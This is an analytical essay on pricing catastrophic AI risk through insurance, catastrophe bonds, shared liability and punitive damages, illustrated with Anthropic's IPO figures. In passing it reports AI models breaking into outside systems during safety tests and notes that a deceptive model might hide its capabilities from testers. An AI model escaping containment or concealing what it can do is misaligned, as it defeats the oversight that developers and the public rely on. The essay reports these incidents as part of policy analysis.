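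Insurance could also support rules that the government does not enforce. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, suggested this in autumn 2026 when discussing a voluntary agreement among AI companies on safety controls. Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives from having to pay claims themselves. Sacks said that if employees had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny that protection. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage employees from reporting it.

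## Can a premium for catastrophic AI harm be priced?

Every proposal for compulsory AI insurance needs somebody to set the premium. The insurer has to charge developers enough in total to pay its claims and stay solvent. If the premium is also meant to reward safety, the insurer has to judge which developers are safer and charge them less.

An insurer could collect enough in total while badly mispricing individual developers. Suppose five frontier developers each carry $2 billion of cover. Their yearly chance of causing a claim for the full amount averages 1%, but ranges from 0.2% for the safest to 3% for the most dangerous. Charging each developer $20 million plus a loading would bring in enough overall. But before the loading, the most dangerous developer would pay a third of its expected claims and the safest would pay five times its expected claims, and neither would pay less by becoming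 safer.

CSIS reports that in 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against the insurance industry's nine standard criteria for insurability. Generative AI failed three outright and strained five more. According to CSIS, the most basic failure is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the customers' claimed safety controls exist.

### What a claims record would need

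Under a common actuarial standard, an insurer fully trusts a claims record only once it contains 1,082 claims. The number comes from wanting a 90% chance that the observed count falls within 5% of its long-run average. If claims are independent and the average count is *n*, the count has a standard deviation of about √*n*, and 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. So

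1.645 × √*n* = 0.05 × *n*, which gives *n* ≈ 1,082.

The car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied would have collected about 1,080 liability claims in about two weeks. An insurer covering five AI developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, would see one claim every 20 years on average and need more than 21,000 years to collect as many. Those claims would show only the average risk across the five developers. To trust one developer's own record, the insurer would need about 108,000 years of data on that developer.

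Even an insurer that accepted an error of up to 50% would need 11 claims, which would take about 220 years. Under the usual rule for shorter records, a record's credibility is the square root of the ratio of its claims to 1,082, so a record with one catastrophe would get a weight of 3%.

An insurer can learn little from a clean record about a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe. After ten years, a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing one and a developer with a 0.2% chance would probably both have clean records, based mostly on models they no longer sell.

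### Disasters that somebody has to imagine

An insurer with no past claims to work from can ask experts to imagine disasters and estimate their likelihood and cost, as terrorism modelers did after 2001. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI, with one group writing the scenarios and another pricing them.

In each round, the writers write a detailed scenario that ends in disaster. Underwriters who did not help write it estimate its yearly probability and its cost. A coordinating body multiplies the two, adds the result to a running total, publishes the scenario with its estimates, and asks for another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars. Five thousand people ride in them before the city shuts down the subway.

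If the underwriters estimate that this story has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, it adds $20 million a year to the expected loss. At some points in the story, somebody could have stopped it. For instance, the developer might have noticed the terrorist's questions and alerted the police. An insurer could ask the underwriters to price the story again with that precaution in place. If they halve the probability, the precaution prevents $10 million of expected loss a year, and an insurer covering the whole loss could offer a discount of up to that amount.

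Scenarios can therefore produce both a total price and a price for a precaution, but nobody can check either number. If the true probability is 1 in 20,000, the precaution is worth $1 million instead of $10 million, and no claims record would reveal the mistake. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses can't be checked against real ones. They handle this in their mathematical model by assuming that errors in the loss estimates average out to zero, which they won't if the underwriters all share a mistaken idea. The paper also proves that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the total. But it compares the analyst's total with the underwriters' estimates, so the proof can't show that those estimates are right.

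The proposal builds on the Treasury's yearly exercise in which terrorism insurers estimate what a specified attack would cost. They don't estimate how likely the attack is, so the exercise gives no evidence that underwriters can do so. One year's scenario was a radioactive car bomb exploding at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. That exact event has practically no chance of happening, so an underwriter setting a premium would have to price the whole class of similar attacks. The classes also must not overlap, or the total would count the same risk twice.

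Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart does have one clear benefit. A vivid story can frighten the people who wrote it, and underwriters who had no part in writing it are freer to decide that it is nearly impossible.

### Near misses

AI developers have already had accidents that an insurer might treat as near misses. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The insurer could use the nuclear regulator's method to estimate the chance that such an incident would have ended in catastrophe.

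Suppose developers have three break-ins of this kind a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $30 million a year if one break-in in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe, but $300,000 if it is one in 100,000. The nuclear regulator can narrow a range like this because it has an engineering model of each plant, and because operators regularly test equipment such as emergency generators. For the break-in, an insurer would need to estimate the chance that the models would have attacked a power company instead, that nobody would have noticed in time, and that the damage would have spread, but there are no comparable failure records for those steps.

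Counting near misses could also rank developers in the wrong order. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a developer that tests its models less would tend to have fewer such incidents and look safer. An insurer would at least have to adjust the count for how much each developer's agents do, both in tests and for customers.

Selective disclosure distorts the count further. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the available data on AI harms come from voluntary public reports, so the data mostly cover harms that companies could not hide. They also note that if a criminal uses an AI model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part. A premium based on reported incidents would therefore be lowest for the most secretive developer, unless the insurer could inspect each developer's logs itself.

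Near misses are more useful for setting conditions of coverage than for setting premiums. After one developer's models escape from a test, an insurer can require all its customers to isolate their test systems better without needing to know the probability of a catastrophe.

### Tests, audits and safety scores

An insurer can also examine the developer's models and practices directly. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* reports that underwriters now ask for evaluation results and model cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the lack of loss data matters less for AI than it did for early nuclear reactors, because anyone with access to a live AI system can stress-test it quite cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming.

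Cheap testing works well for common errors, such as those at the 2% rate in Munich Re's policies, but much less well for rare ones. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in every 10 million tasks. If customers give it a billion tasks a year, about 100 will end in serious harm. Testers drawing tasks at random would have to run about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure. Red-teamers improve those odds by deliberately trying to cause failures, but their results show how the model behaves under attack, not how often attacks will occur. Carpenter and colleagues add that testers are limited by the hazards they have thought of, and that a deceptive model might conceal what it can do.

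Before giving a discount for a good score, an insurer would want evidence that developers with better scores cause less harm. Car insurers have that evidence from thousands of crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Insurers could test the scores against smaller harms, but they would need data on companies that avoided the harm as well as those that suffered it. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13% of the surveyed companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. They give no figure for the companies without a breach. If 97% of those companies also lacked the controls, breaches were just as common among companies with the controls as among those without them.

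A developer may also raise its score without becoming safer. It could train a model on problems like those in the test, or write a safety policy that its engineers ignore. The insurance lawyer David Halbreich, who advises policyholders, told Help Net Security that a risk manager can more easily vouch that a company has a policy than that anyone follows it. He also advises companies to insist that a misstatement in an application will not void the whole insurance policy. Insurers that agree to this give up one of their cheapest ways of keeping applicants honest. They could compensate by using their own testers and changing the tests without notice, but a developer that could go to another insurer might refuse those terms.

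Even a good score goes out of date quickly. A driver usually changes little between January and June, but an AI developer may replace its best model in that time or give the old one new tools. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. An insurer that used that result to set a 2026 premium would be relying on a test of models several generations old.

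Trout says cyber insurers have partly solved this problem by scanning their customers' systems continuously instead of sending a yearly questionnaire. An AI insurer could similarly require new tests before each major release and adjust the premium immediately. However, a scanner looks for known weaknesses, and a new model may have abilities that nobody has written a test for.

For now, tests and audits can justify refusing to insure a developer that fails an obvious check, but an insurer can't use them to work out whether a developer scoring 80 out of 100 should pay 5% or 50% less than one scoring 60.

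### When one flaw hits several developers

Five developers would be a very small pool even if their risks were unrelated, and the risks are probably related. Developers train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. A developer that copies a rival's technique may also copy a weakness. Many large customers use models from several developers, so a single criminal campaign against those customers could lead to claims against all of those developers.

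The table uses the earlier example of five developers, each with $2 billion of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a claim. In the right-hand column, half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that would hit all five at once.

| | Independent risks | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of at least one claim in a year | 4.9% | 3.0% |
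| Chance of more than $4 billion in claims in a year | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 200 |

The shared flaw makes quiet years more common and bad years far worse. An insurer that could safely hold $4 billion if claims were independent would need $10 billion to cover claims from the shared flaw. If investors want a 10% annual return on the extra $6 billion, each developer's annual premium rises by $120 million, six times its expected claims. Nobody knows whether the shared part of the risk is closer to 5% or 50%.

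Testing developers one at a time would miss the risk that they all fail together. A developer that trains its models differently from its rivals might score no better than they do, yet it would reduce that risk. The insurer's other customers could also file claims, since most companies rely on a handful of underlying models, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bypassing insurers and selling the risk to investors. The idea comes from catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes.

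A developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors, mostly hedge funds and similar institutions, would pay money into the entity, which would hold it in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like a premium. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended. Because the money would be set aside from the start, victims wouldn't have to rely on an insurer staying solvent.

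AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

- **Court awards** would match the developer's legal liability closely, but victims and investors might wait years for a judgment.
- **A measured event**, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly. It might also release it when little harm had occurred, or fail to when a lot had.
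- **Total AI losses across the industry** would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame, but would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

A bond could also use both a measured trigger and a court, with the trigger moving the money into escrow and the court deciding whether to pay it out. In drought insurance, a measured trigger avoids moral hazard because a government can't change the rainfall. It wouldn't avoid moral hazard for AI, because developers can affect how likely their own systems are to misbehave.

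The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. It adds four to six times that amount as a charge for uncertainty, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers paid $10 million each, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. The 2% is a guess, though, and both the coupon and the amount raised depend on it.

Real prices might replace the guess, but they would need interpreting:

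expected loss = coupon ÷ (1 + risk multiple),

where the risk multiple is the charge for uncertainty divided by the expected loss. On past catastrophe bonds it has ranged from about 2 to 5. A coupon of 12% would therefore imply an expected loss of anywhere from 2% to 4% a year. It could be lower still, because an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time, and investors would want extra pay for losing money on both. Unsold bonds would be just as ambiguous. AI Frontiers suggests they would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, but investors might simply distrust the wording of the trigger.

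Prices could be more useful for judging which developer is safer. If two developers sold bonds with identical triggers on the same day, investors' general dislike of AI risk would affect both bonds. If one developer had to pay 14% and the other 10%, the gap would mostly reflect what investors thought of the two companies.

Investors would need information to form that opinion. The AI Frontiers proposal calls for an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, drawing on work by testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, and would add a surcharge to the coupon of any developer that scored badly. The index would have the same weaknesses as other safety scores, and if investors had no other information, their prices would only repeat the index, including its errors. The requirement that developers publish risk data and submit to outside audits may therefore be more useful than the bond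 itself.

### Are crude prices good enough?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price AI cover by a company's size and industry, which they say is how most insurers price cyber cover. They argue that this may keep insurers solvent but gives developers no reason to expect lower premiums if they spend money on safety. Trout largely accepts that insurers may be unable to price the safety of each company's technology, but he thinks insurance could still do a lot of good.

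Insurers have a decent record with hazards they recognize, even when they have little data. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Life insurers, who plan for pandemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business interruption insurers had not seriously considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers mainly fail when they never thought of a hazard, as with the September 11 attacks.

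This evidence is weaker than it looks. Life insurers had records of past epidemics, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Trout himself says that cyber insurers' profits come partly from low coverage limits and exclusions, as well as from accurate pricing. It is also too easy to decide after a loss that the hazard was unforeseen. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had paid for attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but they did not foresee how large an attack could be. Trout attributes the surge in ransomware claims to the pandemic, which nobody had allowed for. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, and ransomware was already a familiar crime.

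Recognizing a hazard can also lead insurers to stop covering it. In the late 1990s, repeated warnings about the "Y2K" computer bug led insurers to take extensive action to exclude it from their policies. They also pressed customers to fix their systems, so the exclusions may have done some good. Trout expects insurers who learn about AI catastrophes to exclude them too, which is one reason he wants to make cover compulsory.

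The prices insurers mention today reflect how little they know about the risk. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout says insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. On that basis, the AI prices imply a claim for the full limit every 17 to 42 years. An insurer charging that much for a small enough limit will probably stay solvent even if its estimate is poor. Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million.

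His other reason is that a crude premium still rises as a company does more business. If each additional customer raises a developer's premium, the developer has some reason to expand more slowly, even though being careful doesn't lower the premium.

How well this works depends on what the insurer counts. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test that brought in no revenue, so the test would not have raised a premium based on revenue. A small company training a dangerous model would also pay very little under such a premium. A premium based on computing power, or on how many agents a developer runs internally and for customers, would more closely track the activity that causes the danger. Insurers would need access to the developer's records to charge that way, but measuring computing power or counting agents is far easier than judging safety.

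Schwarcz and Wolff think that insurers won't pay for expert assessments because competitors would undercut them. This is convincing for a cyber policy costing $40,000, but less so for a very large policy. A $500 million policy priced at 6% would bring in $30 million a year, and the insurer could spend $3 million of it on engineers to examine one developer. A mutual or a compulsory pool would have no competitors to undercut it. But more spending on inspections wouldn't supply the missing evidence about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff say there is little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. An inspector would therefore still have to guess how large a discount each safeguard deserves.

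Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, and put the American cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion. That growth is some evidence that insurers can find an acceptable total price for AI risks. It is much weaker evidence that premiums can reward safety, since cyber insurance grew large without most insurers learning how much any single precaution reduced losses.

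On the evidence so far, Trout is probably right that insurers could cover recognized hazards, up to a modest limit, at a price that keeps them solvent. Schwarcz and Wolff are probably also right that this price would not closely reflect how safe each developer is.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

No pricing method helps with losses above what an insurer can pay. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster of that size, the expected harm would be $1.6 billion a year. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit would have an expected cost of only $200,000 a year. If a precaution halved that chance, it would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year, but the insurer could take at most $100,000 off the premium.

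Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether even more people died. The article recommends punitive damages, as Weil does.

The hope expressed in AI Frontiers is that the precautions investors reward would also make extinction less likely. Some would, since better isolation of test systems could prevent both a $500 million break-in and something far worse. But a developer trying to lower its coupon would choose the precautions that most reduce the insured losses, which may not be the ones that matter most in the worst case.

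Even an insurer with unlimited money would have no reason to charge for the risk that an AI system kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. An insurer that ignored this risk would never lose money by doing so, and it could undercut any competitor that included it in the premium.

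## Would the premium be large enough to change a frontier developer's decisions?

Even if an insurer knew exactly how safe each developer was, a premium discount would change a developer's plans only if it exceeded the cost of the precaution required to get it. Anthropic's IPO filing has enough figures to make this comparison for one developer, although several of the inputs below are assumptions.

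### A few hours of revenue

If Anthropic had to buy the $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes, at a rate on line of 6% to 10%, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. The rate is the least certain input, because the insurers who mentioned it to Trout were talking about limits of a few hundred million dollars at most. If a safe developer got 25% off, which is more than three times the average discount that Jin and Vasserman's monitored drivers earned, it would save $30 million to $50 million a year.

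At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's recent sales projected to $81 billion in revenue a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The premium would be about 0.15% to 0.25% of that, and the discount would equal three to five and a half hours of revenue. Actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and at that pace the discount would equal four to six and a half hours of revenue. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which the discount would have reduced by about 2% at most.

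The same policy would have mattered more a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion. The premium would have been 2.6% to 4.4% of that, and the discount would have equaled two and a half to four days of revenue. If legislators fix the limit in dollars, the incentive will shrink relative to revenue as developers grow. For a developer with $200 million in revenue, the discount would equal 15% to 25% of revenue, but the premium would be at least 60%, so the developer might have to close.

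### What the policy limit does to the reward

An insurer has to be able to afford the discount too. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the disaster does harm *H*, and the policy has a limit *M*, the insurer's expected saving is

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × the smaller of *H* and *M*.

Suppose a developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution halves that chance. The precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society. The table shows how much of that $1 billion the insurer would save, assuming courts would hold the developer liable for all the harm.

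| Policy limit | Insurer's expected saving per year | Share of the benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 2% |
| $200 billion | $200 million | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 100% |

With a $2 billion limit, the insurer saves $2 million in expected claims, far less than the $30 million to $50 million assumed above. To save $30 million, a precaution would have to cut the yearly chance of a full claim by 1.5 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was only 0.2%. An insurer that charges $120 million either thinks claims are much more likely than that or is charging mainly for its own uncertainty. If it is charging for uncertainty, a developer might earn a bigger discount by opening its records to the insurer's engineers than by making a disaster less likely.

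Shareholders bear the loss above the limit until the company has nothing left. At the IPO price, Anthropic's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If the disaster wiped out that value, halving the disaster's probability would be worth $1.1 billion a year to the shareholders, or 22 times the largest discount. A company that still neglects the precaution probably has one of the problems Trout lists, such as overconfidence or a race for market share, and a further discount of $50 million is unlikely to fix it.

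### What safety decisions cost

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It also postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026). Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a new model against theft, though the two delays may overlap. OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

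Neither company has published what these decisions cost. A training delay costs Anthropic far less than the roughly $9.3 billion it takes in over six weeks, because it keeps selling its existing models. It loses or postpones only the extra sales the new model would have brought. Those sales could be large. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, although many of those customers would presumably have bought an older model if the new one had been late.

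Assume that the new model would bring in $20 billion more over a year than the older ones, and that Anthropic keeps 40% of it, or $8 billion, after computing and other costs. (Its adjusted operating margin was about 15% in the third quarter, but an extra sale is probably more profitable than the average one.) If the delay pushes all of this back by six weeks and destroys none of it, Anthropic loses only the return it could have earned on the money in the meantime. At 10% a year, this is

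$8 billion × 10% × 42/365 ≈ $92 million.

If competitors keep to their own schedules and make the model obsolete on the same date as before, Anthropic loses six weeks of those profits for good:

$8 billion × 42/365 ≈ $920 million.

The true cost of the delay is probably between the two estimates. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Even the low estimate is nearly twice the largest discount. If the delay earned a $50 million discount every year for several years, it would pay for itself in about two years. But most revenue comes from models under six months old, so the developer would probably have to earn the discount again with each model.

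Staff and computing are also expensive. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is more than $100 million a year. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. At that rate, setting aside another 1% for safety testing would cost about $400 million a year.

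A pause can also leave rented chips idle. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to the filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a tenth of those chips stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $430 million. In practice, it could use many of them to serve customers or run safety tests.

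Some useful precautions cost much less than the discount. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an outside testing company had left the internet connected. For $30 million, Anthropic could hire 30 engineers at $1 million each to check every test environment. But cost can hardly explain why nobody disconnected the internet. An insurer's engineer who noticed the connection would have done more good than a discount for developers that isolate their tests properly.

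Anthropic delayed its model when no insurer was offering it a discount, so it had other reasons. Protecting a model from theft also protects the company's most valuable property. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always. After reading the prospectus, thezvi also concluded that Anthropic would not slow the industry's pace on its own. If Anthropic slowed down for long, rivals could take customers worth far more than $50 million a year.

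### The premium or limit that would match those costs

The table works backward from the cost of each decision, assuming the developer makes one a year. The third and fourth columns keep the 25% discount and the 6% to 10% rate. The last column assumes instead that the insurer passes on exactly what it saves in expected claims when a precaution halves the 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

| Safety decision | Yearly cost | Premium needed | Limit needed at 6–10% | Limit needed if the discount equals expected savings |
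|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, sales only postponed | $92 million | $368 million | $3.7–6.1 billion | $92 billion |
| 100 more safety staff | $100 million | $400 million | $4–6.7 billion | $100 billion |
| 1% more computing for safety | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $16–27 billion | $400 billion |
| Six-week delay, sales lost | $920 million | $3.7 billion | $37–61 billion | $920 billion |

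None of these limits is available, since insurers are unlikely to offer much more than $500 million. The rate would probably also change for larger policies. Higher layers should cost less per dollar of coverage because fewer disasters would be costly enough to reach them, but insurers might charge more for concentrating so much capital on one company.

Even the smallest limit in the last column is 46 times the $2 billion that Trout proposes, so a discount based on expected claims couldn't pay for any of these decisions under his mandate. A discount could pay for them only if the insurer thought claims were much more likely, or made the discount larger than its savings on claims.

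### Losing cover altogether

An insurer's refusal to cover a developer could have a much larger effect than the discount. If the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, Anthropic would lose about $222 million in revenue for each day it could not get cover, more than the highest estimate of its yearly premium. Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that insurance could help police AI by making guardrails a condition of cover.

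However, a developer might doubt that an insurer would actually refuse to cover it. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, and many of them would urge the government to keep its models running. An insurer that covered five developers on equal terms would also lose a fifth of its premiums by refusing one.

The insurer could more believably refuse to cover just a new model until the developer fixed a particular fault, while the developer kept selling its older models. On the assumptions above, six weeks without the new model would cost Anthropic between $92 million and $920 million. Some specialist policies already apply only to a named model, so insurers have a contract they could adapt. For the refusal to work, the law would have to require separate cover for each release.

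A regulator could do the same without an insurer. Amodei has proposed that regulators be able to block releases, and even training, when they consider the risk unacceptable. An insurer's advantage would be that it loses money if it approves a dangerous model. But with a $2 billion limit, it would lose the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $1 trillion disaster, so it would have little reason to take more care to prevent the larger one.

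### What investors learn from insurance

If an insurer excludes catastrophic AI harm, shareholders bear the loss instead, but in the example this adds little incentive for a rich developer. Losing a $2 billion policy would raise the value of the precaution to Anthropic's shareholders by only $2 million a year, when they already had $1.1 billion a year at stake.

Exclusions and premiums might matter more as information for investors than as costs. The IPO valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar securities. If news of a high premium lowered the share price by 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.5 billion, as much as the largest discount would be worth over 30 years. A developer might improve its security to avoid that loss, even though the premium itself was trivial.

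The IPO is some evidence against this. Anthropic warned investors about existential risks and the possibility of large uninsured losses, and it still sold its shares for $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Bloomberg Law says investors had reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available. But these warnings applied to the whole industry, and most investors had presumably heard them before. If Anthropic had to pay 10% for cover while a competitor paid 6%, investors would learn something new about Anthropic in particular.

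Companies usually keep their premiums private, so a mandate would have to require developers to publish them. Investors might also prefer the less careful company. Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, so some investors could see a long pause as a reason to sell. Even investors who wanted more caution would have limited power, because a special class of share leaves the founders largely in control, according to thezvi.

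### Making rivals pay after a disaster

Shared residual liability could put much more at stake for developers than a premium would. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that developers cover a rival's unpaid damages, with each developer's share based on its own risk.

Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The one responsible pays $200 billion and the other four share the remaining $800 billion, so a developer with a quarter share would owe $200 billion. If it helped halve the risk at its four rivals, its yearly chance of having to pay for harm a rival caused would fall from about 0.8% to 0.4%, an expected saving of $800 million a year. That is at least 16 times the premium discount, and enough to justify sharing expensive safety research with competitors. Friedman thinks developers would share it, since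 a safety tool that rivals can copy is hard to profit from at present.

The $800 million figure applies only if the developer could pay its share. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion would value the same reduction in risk at only $40 million.

Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. None of these reflects how careful the developer is. A developer that cut its share from 25% to 20% by using less computing power would save an expected $320 million a year, but one that made its existing models safer would not lower its share. The formula would therefore discourage size more than carelessness unless it included a safety score, which would be as hard to verify as the scores insurers would use.

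Friedman also considers making the other developers pay before the responsible developer has run out of money, for instance if it is close to an important safety breakthrough. This would give the responsible developer less reason to be careful. He suggests treating the payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the developer survived. His scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable.

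### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's proposal to add the cost of an uninsurable disaster to the damages for smaller accidents would come closest to giving a developer the full $1 billion reward. Suppose the developer in the example causes one minor accident a year, costing $10 million, and one such accident in 500 turns into the $1 trillion disaster. The court would add $2 billion to the damages for each minor accident. Halving the number of accidents would then save the developer an average of $1 billion a year in added damages, which is what the precaution is worth to society.

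Allowing insurers to pay these punitive damages would also make the premium much larger. An insurer expecting one $2 billion award a year would have to charge more than $2 billion, and could offer a $1 billion discount for the precaution. But in the many states that forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, a developer with $200 million would treat the $2 billion award as a $200 million one.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. In the example, the award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would award them even when the conduct was neither. Legislators could avoid some of these limits by creating a separate fee for dangerous accidents, but somebody would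 still have to estimate the chance of disaster.

The scheme also works best for precautions that prevent both small accidents and disasters. Suppose a developer installs a system that quickly shuts down an AI agent after it has broken into another company. The break-ins continue, so the developer keeps paying $2 billion for each one, unless the court recognizes that a break-in is now less likely to become a disaster. A developer facing a $2 billion award for a $10 million accident would also have a strong incentive to hide the accident.

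Liability had political support in late 2026, but that support did not extend to Weil's version of it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Amodei wanted to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, but he wrote that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for an accident, however close it came to a disaster.
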